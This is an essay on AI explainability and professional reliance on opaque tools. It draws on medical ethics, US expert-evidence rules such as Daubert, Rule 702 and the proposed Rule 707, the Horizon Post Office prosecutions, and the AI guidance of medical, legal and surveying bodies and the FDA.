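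But Mary's question could mean several things. She may want to know what is causing her risk. Examining how the network works might not tell her, because hair colour can help predict a cancer without causing it. She may want to know why she should believe the figure, and the doctor can answer that by telling her what happened to earlier women with similar scores. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, counts rigorous validation as part of the explainability that patients and physicians need for their autonomy. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that informed consent has never required doctors to explain how every treatment works. Many places require them to disclose risks, benefits and alternatives. He thinks they should probably also disclose that a tool is opaque.

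The question about hormones is harder to handle this way. Suppose the system rated them low because many women in its records stopped taking them. If Mary is certain that she would keep taking them, the low rating is a poor guide for her, but she could point this out only if someone knew the reason for the rating. Validation can show that the ratings are right for most women, but Mary can't use it to find out that she is an exception. Bjerring and Busch admit that their cases are extreme and that many useful systems will be less opaque. Their argument is strongest where a patient might know something relevant to the system's reasons.

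### What institutions owe to citizens

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure wants organisations to have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify the algorithmic decisions they make about people. The argument rests on public reason, an idea in political philosophy whose best-known modern defender is John Rawls. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* quotes Jonathan Quong's definition, which says that laws and political institutions must be justifiable to each of us from some common point of view, despite our deep disagreements. As Da Silva sets out the argument, institutions owe people reasons they can assess for decisions that affect their wellbeing, rights and opportunities. An organisation cannot give such reasons if nobody can explain how its system reached the decision.

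Maclure answers the usual objection, that human minds are opaque too, by arguing that institutions make up for this. Hearings, appeals and administrative reviews bring people's reasons into the open, he argues, and nothing comparable turns code into reasons. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* supports this contrast by pointing out that outsiders who know a society's habits and norms can often find the reasons for a human decision, even when the person who made it can't give them. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque, because a person who gives a reason today can hold herself to it tomorrow, and other people can complain if she doesn't.

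Da Silva argues that Maclure's position faces a dilemma. If public reason requires knowing how each conclusion came about, it rules out a lot of accepted medicine. If it requires only good reasons for allowing a tool, existing institutions can supply them. In Canada, a medical AI tool may go through trials overseen by an ethics board, a review of its safety and efficacy, and a province's assessment of its quality and cost. Clinicians who use it must follow professional guidelines. Da Silva concedes that some tools don't go through all of these checks and that critics often find the standards of evidence too low. He would strengthen the institutions, for instance with regular outside audits, and he defends opaque tools mainly where the risk is lower.

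He tests his view on a tool that keeps meeting high standards in varied populations, even though an analysis of its inputs yields a bizarre explanation of its recommendations. He would investigate but keep the tool in use. That seems reasonable in medicine, where clinics often learn whether a recommendation was right, as when a laboratory examines a mole the tool flagged.

It is less convincing for the claimant whose benefit an office has stopped. The system's approval explains why the office uses it, but not why her payments stopped, and there may be no later test to show who was right. Da Silva thinks opaque tools can meet Norman Daniels and James Sabin's widely used standard for rationing health care, which includes a chance to appeal. But a claimant who doesn't know the ground for a decision can't say what is wrong with it. An appeal officer could decide the case afresh, and the reasons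 would then be the officer's own. Maclure's argument therefore fits public offices better than the skin clinic.

### Taking a moral view on trust

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. Suppose a man gives up meat because a wise friend tells him that eating it is wrong. He may know it is wrong, but if his family ask him to justify himself, he can only refer them to his friend. For Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. She holds that justifying oneself to others requires this understanding. Professionals have to justify their actions to others, so they seem to need it.

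The argument does not apply to a diagnosis. Whether a mole is cancerous is a question of fact, and people often rely on experts for facts without losing any moral understanding. The doctor can accept the tool's conclusion that a mole may well be cancerous and still understand why it is right to remove such a mole. She could explain why to the patient, and she would advise differently if he were dying of something else.

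It does apply when the output is about what to do. Holm argues that no output alone can settle what to do, because the answer also depends on what the patient values. Babic and colleagues describe a similar case in which an automated system places Tom low in the queue for a kidney. They say that justifying his place takes moral reasoning about factors such as his need, his chance of surviving the operation and whether race played any part. An official who had just accepted the ranking could not justify it to Tom, however accurate the system's medical predictions were. She would fail Hills's test just as badly if she had followed a printed rule without considering its point.

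### Systems that people can read

A hospital could avoid many of these problems by choosing an interpretable system. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) accept that the comparison with unexplained drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque tools, but they defend a preference for interpretable ones. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and they reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be one too.

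They mainly argue that an accurate tool helps patients only if clinicians use it well. People often reject an algorithm's output even when it outperforms them, and are more likely to if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. In an invented example, an opaque tool flags 95 of every 100 cancers, but doctors dismiss a fifth of those flags and so act on 76 cancers. If an interpretable tool flags only 90 and doctors dismiss one flag in twenty, they act on about 85, so the less accurate tool could save more people.

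Whether doctors behave like this is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they may not. Da Silva cites a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people using a simple model with few features did not follow its recommendations more closely when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Patients may not share the preference either. Hatherley and colleagues report that members of citizens' juries were less likely to prioritise interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

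Choosing an interpretable model may not always reduce accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models can do as well as neural networks when the data consist of naturally meaningful items, such as age or blood pressure. She would keep opaque systems out of high-stakes decisions unless developers have shown that no interpretable one can match them. Hatherley and colleagues add that, in some studies, researchers have made image-recognition systems more interpretable with little loss of accuracy. Babic and colleagues are more doubtful that an equally good simple model always exists for images and text. A benefits office that works from income and household size can therefore probably find an interpretable model as accurate as an opaque one, but a clinic that works from photographs may not.

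Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, readable formula for allocating organs that is fair except for penalising patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't necessarily make people trust it. But people can object to the penalty only because they can read the formula. Few patients drive red sports cars, so an audit comparing outcomes by age and race could easily miss the same penalty in an opaque system.

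### Which kind of understanding each argument requires

A professional might understand how the tool works in general, why it gave a particular output, or why the decision is right for the person it affects. Hills's argument requires only the last of these. The argument from answerability also requires enough general knowledge of the tool to defend relying on it, but not knowledge of its inner workings.

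Chan's argument mostly requires the clinician to know why a treatment suits the patient and roughly how it works. Only his demand that the clinician explain the diagnosis itself requires knowing the reason for the AI's output. This is the weakest part of his case, because honesty and good validation can serve much of the same purpose. Bjerring and Busch's argument does require knowing the reason for the output, at least when the patient might have an answer to it. So does Maclure's, but he places the duty on the organisation, which could meet it through an engineer or a reviewing officer even if the professional could not. Hatherley and colleagues want clinicians to be able to see the grounds of an output because they expect better results for patients, so their case depends on whether seeing those grounds improves clinicians' decisions.

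## Deciding which expert conclusions to trust: the rules of the courts

Judges had to rely on conclusions they could not follow long before opaque AI tools existed. To decide whether a drug caused a child's birth defect, for example, a court needs epidemiology and toxicology, which few judges or jurors have studied. Courts therefore let expert witnesses give opinions, while other witnesses must mostly stick to what they saw or heard.

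In the United States, a judge first decides whether an expert's evidence is sound enough for the jury to hear. Lawyers call this gatekeeping. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury decides how much weight to give it. American courts have changed the criteria for admitting expert evidence more than once.

### From general acceptance to reliability

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted the jury to hear from a psychologist who had tested his truthfulness by measuring his blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in Frye v. United States (1923) an appeals court agreed. It held that an expert's method must have gained general acceptance in its field, and that the blood pressure test had not.

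A judge who applies Frye identifies the relevant specialists and finds out whether they accept the method, so she does not have to assess the science herself. A judge with no scientific training can do this, but the test excludes sound new methods until the specialists accept them. The result also depends on whom she counts as a specialist. For example, people who give lie-detector tests for a living tend to accept lie detectors.

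The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). Two boys had serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. None of more than 30 published studies had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data. Under Daubert, the judge has to decide for herself whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it bears on the question in the case. The Court suggested that she consider:

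- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so. The Court drew here on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could prove it false (falsifiability);
- whether other scientists have reviewed it before publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards for how people use it;
- whether specialists generally accept it, which is now one consideration among several.

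In Daubert, the Court told judges to examine the expert's method, not the conclusion. It soon qualified this in General Electric v. Joiner (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with huge doses of PCBs. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and need not accept the expert's word that the two connect. It also told appeal courts to overturn these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can lawfully reach opposite decisions about the same method.

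Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who rely on experience. A tyre had blown out on a family's minivan, killing a passenger, and a tyre analyst blamed a defect. He reasoned that misuse would have left at least two of four signs on the tyre, and he did not find two. The Court accepted that someone can learn to judge a worn tyre by looking at it. But it saw no evidence that other experts used this two-sign test, and noted that he could not say even roughly how far the tyre had travelled. It expected an expert to be as rigorous in court as specialists are in their ordinary work.

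The analyst resembles an opaque tool because he looked at an object and classified it using a skill he could only partly explain. The Court did not object to his relying on such a skill, but it wanted evidence that the skill was good enough for the fine distinction this tyre required.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains most of these principles. The party that calls an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods are reliable, and the opinion reliably applies them to the facts of the case. The words "more likely than not" were added in 2023. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the rule was amended because many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight, leaving the jury to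 decide whether an expert's method was reliable.

A clinic could ask the same questions about its mole tool. A hospital can decide once, before it buys the tool, whether the data and the method are good enough, but whether the tool's record applies has to be decided for each patient. A doctor who relies on the tool for a patient unlike the people in the validation study is making the same sort of leap that Joiner's experts made from mice to humans.

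### Choosing between experts without being one

Rule 702 requires a judge to recognise a reliable method, though not to understand an expert's conclusion as the expert does. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, doubts that most judges and jurors can recognise one. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone proposes that twelve people who are not mathematicians hear both groups and decide who is right. Brewer thinks courts do something disturbingly close to this whenever scientific experts contradict each other.

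He considers four ways in which a non-expert could choose between experts. She could assess the substance of what each expert says, but if she could do that reliably, she would not need experts. She could instead apply general standards of good reasoning, such as whether an expert contradicts himself. This will expose some bad experts, but a competent expert can be consistent and still wrong, and both sides usually hire competent ones.

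She could also judge by how confident and sincere the expert seems. Lawyers choose and rehearse witnesses with this in mind, and a manner that wins over a jury has little to do with being right about epidemiology. Her remaining option is to judge by credentials and reputation, which are better evidence. But opposing experts often have equally impressive ones, and deciding which degree or post matters for the disputed question takes some knowledge of the field. If she asks another expert about that, she has to decide whether to trust him.

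Brewer concludes that a non-expert's choice between experts is "epistemically arbitrary" unless she understands the aims and methods of science. He means that she has no good reason to think she has picked the right expert, even if she has. He thinks litigants are entitled to a fair hearing and also to a decision-maker whose reasoning about the facts is not arbitrary. He calls this second entitlement intellectual due process. He proposes giving such cases to people who have both the legal authority to decide them and enough scientific training to follow the evidence.

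This is a modest version of the understanding view. Brewer wants a judge to know how scientists test claims, which is much less than knowing why a particular expert or tool reached a particular conclusion. He also gives too little credit to track records. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher behind process reliabilism, later pointed out that anyone can check some expert predictions, such as whether an eclipse will occur on a given day. AI tools have an advantage here because a validation study can measure how often a tool has been right, whereas few human experts can say how often they have been.

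Reading that number correctly also takes some knowledge. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues tested whether judges had this knowledge in a survey of 400 American state trial judges, published in 2001. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role that Daubert had given federal judges, whether or not their own state had adopted it. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% of error rate. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the older test from Frye. In a partly dissenting opinion in Daubert, Chief Justice William Rehnquist had said that he did not know what his colleagues meant by falsifiability and suspected that some trial judges would not know either.

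The survey is 25 years old, and a judge in a real case has lawyers to explain the terms. A judge who cannot define falsifiability over the telephone may still notice that nobody has tested an expert's theory. The result for error rates is more worrying, because the case for relying on opaque tools depends on those rates. A judge who does not clearly understand them may not think to ask which kind of error a figure measures.

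### An expert who could not explain his own check

Courts have begun to hear from experts who rely on AI. In Matter of Weber (2024), a court in Saratoga County, New York, heard a dispute over a family trust that owned property in the Bahamas. An expert witness had calculated how much the trust would have earned if the trustee had sold the property and invested the money, and had used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to check his figures. At the hearing he could not remember what he had typed into it, say what sources it had relied on or explain how it worked. He claimed that people in his field generally accepted the use of such tools, but he cited no evidence.

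The judge, Jonathan Schopf, tried Copilot himself. He asked it what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. On one computer it gave $949,070.97, on another $948,209.63 and on a third slightly more than $951,000. He acknowledged that the differences were small but thought that any difference called the tool's reliability into question. When he asked, Copilot replied that experts should verify its calculations before anyone used them in court.

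The three answers differ by about 0.3%, which is less than the variation in many accepted forms of measurement. But this was arithmetic on published prices, which has one right answer for a given set of assumptions, and a spreadsheet would give that answer every time. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Even three identical answers would not have shown that the figure was right.

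The expert's own answers were more damaging. The court could have assessed his Copilot check without an explanation of the tool's internal workings if he had kept his question and the reply and shown that the tool did such sums correctly. He had neither an explanation nor a track record to offer, so his reliance on Copilot would also fail on the reliability view. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should then hold a hearing under Frye, the standard New York still follows.

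Other courts have moved towards disclosure too. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), only a few courts have decided how much of an expert's exchanges with an AI system should enter the record, and they have used their existing rules. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes an Ontario proposal that would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, how it was trained and what they asked it. The Toronto Lawyers' Association replied that the existing rules could already cover such evidence. So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026) reports that a judge in Britain has told experts to be open about using AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council.

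### Presuming that the computer works

English courts once took the opposite approach to computer evidence, with terrible results. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, said it thought the rule impractical. Courts fell back on a presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not.

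The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches and had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often accused them of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Many pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them.

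Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did contest the charge. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults, and she had her own expert witness. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters had sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

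Horizon was ordinary software, and Fujitsu's engineers could trace many of its faults. It was opaque to the subpostmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu kept what they knew to themselves. The presumption made this much worse, because a defendant had to produce evidence that the system was unreliable, and the organisation prosecuting her held that evidence.

None of this counts against relying on a well-tested tool, because the reliability view requires evidence of accuracy, and a court that presumes a computer works is relying on it without any. But the prosecutions show that a track record is little use to the affected person if only the other side can see the failures. A claimant whose benefit stopped because of an error in an official system could easily be in the same position.

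Some people defend the presumption because without it, a prosecutor might need an engineer to vouch for every till receipt. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it for criminal cases in England and Wales. The ministry suggested that the change focus on evidence generated by software and leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. This division would be sensible if lawmakers could define routine material, but American rule-makers have found that hard to do for AI.

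### A rule for AI evidence without an expert

In American federal courts, an expert who relies on an AI tool must satisfy Rule 702. But a party might offer the tool's output without an expert, through a witness who, in Furman's words, merely "pressed the button". The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

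Furman chairs the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The draft it published for comment in August 2025 would require a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert to meet the four requirements that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report indicating that a physician missed a diagnosis. The draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

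The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal. Many people thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. The American Association for Justice warned that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit every day. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford experts on complex AI systems. Some thought there was no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

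WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) raised a different objection, that the text would let in more unreliable evidence. This fear is reasonable, because if a rule sets conditions for admitting AI evidence without an expert, lawyers can learn from them how to get it admitted. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 partly addresses the objection. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and a court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also get advance notice.

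The committee's draft note on applying the rule says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and by establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The note therefore requires better evidence of accuracy when an explanation is missing, but it does not require anyone to explain the individual output.

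A judge would consider whether an AI system's training data represent the population in the case, whether the developer or anyone else has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. She would also ask what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and how much the other side has learned about how the system works. If the courts that tried the subpostmasters had asked that last question about Horizon, they would have found it hard to overlook the missing fault records.

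Bellin prefers to use the hearsay rules, which generally keep out statements made outside court when a party offers them as true. The committee thinks those rules probably do not apply. The usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for another round of comment until technology experts and others had examined it. It heard from them in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts report that the panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The revised draft makes this difficult because it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which arguably includes a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. By 3 November, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary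 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. For now, federal judges must assess AI-generated evidence under the existing rules.

### Deciding without an opponent

Courts handle doubtful evidence through the trial itself as well as through gatekeeping. In Daubert, the Supreme Court said that cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions were the proper means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence. The judge can admit an imperfect method because someone with a strong interest in finding its faults will then challenge it. Before the Boston meeting, LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the committee to consider whether anyone could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

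The doctor in the skin clinic is in this position every day. She may have read the manufacturer's study, but nobody in the consulting room has the job of challenging it. Her patient could ask hard questions, but he is more likely to be worried about his health than about sampling methods. If she asks the courts' questions without an opponent to press them, she may accept the first plausible answer. She is also exposed to the signals Brewer distrusts, such as a well-known manufacturer's reputation and a chatbot's fluent, confident prose, which works much like a good witness's demeanour.

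Hospitals can supply some of the missing opposition. A committee considering a tool could ask one member to argue against buying it, and could also pay for an evaluation by people the manufacturer did not choose. This costs money, but the hospital would do it once for thousands of patients, whereas a court may have to hear the same argument about a method in case after case.

A doctor also cannot exclude evidence as easily as a judge can. If a judge excludes an expert, the party who needed him may lose, because the law determines who loses when proof is missing. A doctor who ignores the tool's flag because its validation was weak still has to decide what to do about the mole, which may be a melanoma. It would be unreasonable for her to discard every warning that fails Rule 702. A doubtful flag might justify a closer look or a second opinion even if it could not justify surgery.

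She has an advantage over a judge, because a clinic that tracks its laboratory results will learn how often the tool's flags are right. Courts seldom find out whether they believed the right expert, and in Misra's case finding out took more than ten years.

A benefits official usually has neither an opponent nor laboratory results to correct her. The claimant can appeal only after the payments have stopped, and often has no lawyer and no way to see the system's errors. If the claimant gives up, as many subpostmasters did when they pleaded guilty, the office may count the case as a success. So an official who relies on an opaque system has more reason than the doctor to insist on independent testing before she uses it, and to make sure claimants can see the results.

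## Knowing enough about the tool: what professional rules require

American judges can use Rule 702 to decide what to ask about an expert's method. Doctors, lawyers and surveyors who use AI get their instructions mainly from professional bodies, many of which have issued rules or advice since 2024. These bodies disagree about how much a professional should know about a tool, and one seems to ask for knowledge that nobody has.

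### Who makes the rules

The medical regulators of New Zealand and the United Kingdom decide who may practise, so doctors there have good reason to read the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) and the UK General Medical Council (GMC)'s page of answers, *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. In the United States, each state's medical board licenses and disciplines its doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents these boards, advises them and their doctors in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024).

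Surveyors, who value and inspect buildings, have the most detailed rules. In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, Pullinger and Rowlands (2025) set out a standard for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) that took effect on 9 March 2026 and binds members worldwide. RICS considers its standards in disciplinary cases and expects courts to consider them too. Ward (2026) reports in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that RICS will review the standard regularly.

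Other bodies can only persuade. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on explainable AI in 2025. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes the policies the AMA added in 2026, many of them aimed at developers, insurers and lawmakers. The World Medical Association, an international federation of medical associations, adopted its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how its model rules of conduct for lawyers apply to AI that generates text, but the state authorities that discipline lawyers can take a different view.

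| Body | What the professional must understand | What someone must record | What someone must tell the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB | The tool's design, training data and outputs, well enough to judge reliability and bias | How the doctor used the result, and her reasons if she departs from it | When and how she uses AI, and what the tool can and cannot do |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | The tool's purpose, main capabilities and limitations, and what its output means for this patient | Any AI use that influences a clinical decision, with reasons for unusual use or a significant departure | That she uses AI, with explicit notice if high-risk AI influences a decision |
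| GMC | Enough to work within her competence | No separate record of AI use, but doctors must report incidents that endanger patients | Other options, uncertainties and limitations |
| AMA | An explanation of the output that she can interpret and act on, and the evidence behind it | Regular audits of the tools that insurers use to review care | From insurers, the clinical logic behind a refusal to pay |
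| World Medical Association | The output, in more depth as the risk and the tool's autonomy increase | How AI recommendations compare with final decisions | The role of AI in the patient's care, and its limitations |
| ABA | The capabilities and limitations of the particular tool | No separate record of AI use | Her use of AI, if the client asks or the output will influence a significant decision |
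| RICS | The basic types of AI, how they fail, and the risks of error and bias | Whether AI materially affects the service and why, plus registers of systems and risks | In writing and in advance, that the firm will use AI |

### How much to know about the tool

The Medical Council of New Zealand tells doctors that they do not need to be AI experts, provided they have a general understanding of what the tool is for and where it falls short. The ABA gives lawyers similar guidance and lets them draw on the expertise of others. The doctor in the skin clinic could probably gain that understanding in a day's training.

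FSMB goes further and wants a doctor to know about a tool's design and training data so that she can judge its reliability and reduce bias. She can know this only if the manufacturer publishes the information, and one doctor has little power to make the manufacturer publish it. FSMB therefore also recommends that hospitals give their doctors performance reports on the tools the hospitals select. A surveying firm must ask the supplier for information before it buys a system and list any gaps in that information as a risk. This requirement is more realistic, although a firm could list the risk and then do nothing about it.

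A professional can also learn about a tool by testing it. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts herself and finding the summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest. This is consistent with the reliability view, because she need not know how the tool writes a summary.

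The ABA does not say how large the test should be, and a small one proves little. Suppose the tool gets one summary in ten wrong, and the lawyer checks 20 that she has picked at random. The chance that she finds no mistakes is

$$(1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.12$$

So about one lawyer in eight who ran this test would conclude that the tool was accurate. Checking 50 would cut the chance of missing the problem to about 0.5%. The same arithmetic applies to the "dip-samples", or occasional checks of a few outputs, that Pullinger and Rowlands suggest as one way for a surveying firm to keep control of its AI.

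The New Zealand guidance sets a stricter condition that has little to do with knowledge of AI. Doctors should use AI only to support work in which they are already skilled, trained and competent. This protects patients from a doctor who cannot recognise an absurd answer. But it also limits AI where supporters of the reliability view would expect it to help most, such as in a practice far from any dermatologist. A doctor there could comply by using the tool only to decide whom to refer, which is already part of her job.

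### Reasons for following the tool

A professional who knows a tool well still needs a reason to act on a particular output. The FSMB expects a doctor who follows an AI recommendation to be ready to give her rationale. If she has none, her conduct may fall below the standard of care (what the law expects of a reasonably competent doctor), "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who unthinkingly removes every mole that an AI tool flags could therefore face criticism even if all of them turned out to be cancerous.

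This follows from answerability, since a lucky result does not give a doctor a reason she lacked when she made the decision. But whether she can give a rationale depends heavily on what FSMB would accept as one. If it would accept the tool's track record and the minor harm of removing a benign mole, the doctor in the skin clinic can give a rationale without knowing why the tool flagged the mole.

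But FSMB also says that a doctor violates her duties if she fails to apply human judgment to any AI output. Suppose she has good evidence that the tool judges moles better than she does and that patients do worse when she overrules it, so she decides always to follow it. On the reliability view, this could be the best use of her judgment, while on the understanding view she has stopped using it. FSMB does not settle the matter. A sensible middle position is that she must check each time that the tool suits the patient and that the photograph is usable, and must consider what else she knows about him, even if she nearly always follows the tool.

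The New Zealand guidance, the ABA opinion and the RICS standard lean towards the reliability view. They ask professionals to know a tool's purpose and limits and to check its results, but the parts on competence do not require professionals to find out how the tool reached each result. The GMC hardly takes a side. It tells doctors that they remain responsible for their decisions, but not what they must understand to make them.

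The AMA's 2025 policy, by contrast, calls for clinical tools that explain their outputs in a form that doctors can interpret and act on. Its scientific council argued that an unexplained output removes the clinician's training and expertise from the decision, because she may feel compelled to act on information whose accuracy she cannot assess. This is too strong, since the doctor in the skin clinic still uses her training to decide whether surgery makes sense given the man's medical history. But the council is right that she cannot use her training to find a mistake in the tool's reasoning.

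The AMA wants AI tools to come with explanations, but its policy says that these cannot replace randomised trials or other evidence of safety. The Malaysian Medical Council also seems to want both explanations and evidence. Jamieson (2026), in *AI in healthcare*, reports that the council's January 2025 guideline tells doctors to use only AI that meets a standard of "reasonable confidence", with criteria that include validation, transparency and explainability. If a tool must meet every criterion, doctors in Malaysia could not use an opaque one, however well it performed in trials.

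The World Medical Association bases the required level of explanation on the risk to the patient and on how far the system acts by itself. For life-and-death decisions, it requires additional safeguards when a full explanation is impossible. This is sensible but incomplete, because the most dangerous decisions are also those in which accuracy saves the most lives. If an opaque tool misses fewer heart attacks than an explainable one, a hospital needs to know which safeguards would be enough to justify using the opaque one. The association requires real-world validation and continuous monitoring of clinical AI in general, but it does not specify safeguards for this situation.

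By 2026 the AMA was more flexible in describing what information doctors need. Henry reports that they should have enough to make sound clinical decisions, which may include, depending on the tool, its data sources and a grade for the strength of the medical evidence. These details are useful when a chatbot recommends a drug, because the doctor can look up the trial it relied on, but much less useful when a tool flags a photograph.

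The AMA demands more of insurers. When an insurer uses AI in refusing to pay for treatment, the AMA wants it to give the doctor and the patient the tool's specific clinical logic, sources and version history. The demand is reasonable, even though doctors have an obvious interest in making refusals harder, because a patient who wants to appeal needs to know why the insurer refused. So does a claimant whose benefit an office has stopped.

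### The American test for clinical software

American law also contains a test that sounds like the understanding view. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's rules for devices. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or body sensors.
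- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

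The test determines whether the FDA regulates the software as a device, not what doctors must do. Congress left the checking to clinicians when they can examine the basis of a recommendation. Otherwise, the FDA can require the manufacturer to show that the product is safe and effective, although it chooses not to enforce its rules for some products. The law therefore permits opaque tools, but treats FDA scrutiny as a substitute for the clinician's own review.

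The skin clinic's tool fails the first condition because it analyses photographs of skin, which the FDA counts as medical images. The tool would still be a device even if the doctor could follow every step of its reasoning.

For software that does not use images or signals, much depends on what "the basis" means. The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. The FDA recommends that they state the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language the general method behind the recommendations, the data they used and the results of any validation studies. The software should warn the clinician about problems with a patient's data, such as a missing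 test result.

Most of this is evidence of reliability. A clinician could have all of it and still not know why the software ranked one treatment above another. The FDA does add that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. One of its examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease based on practice guidelines, which a doctor who doubts the list can read.

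Suppose that a neural network ranks the same treatments, and the manufacturer supplies the inputs, a description of the training data and an excellent validation study. The doctor can review the evidence for the software, but not why it ranked dialysis above a transplant. A manufacturer could argue that this meets the FDA's recommendations, which mention machine learning as one possible method. But that argument would stretch the statute, in which "the basis" means the basis for the recommendations.

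The FDA also thinks that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion despite other evidence. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the machine did not prompt her, and the FDA believes both are more likely when she is in a hurry. In practice, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from his weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape regulation, but not if it predicts his risk over the next 24 hours.

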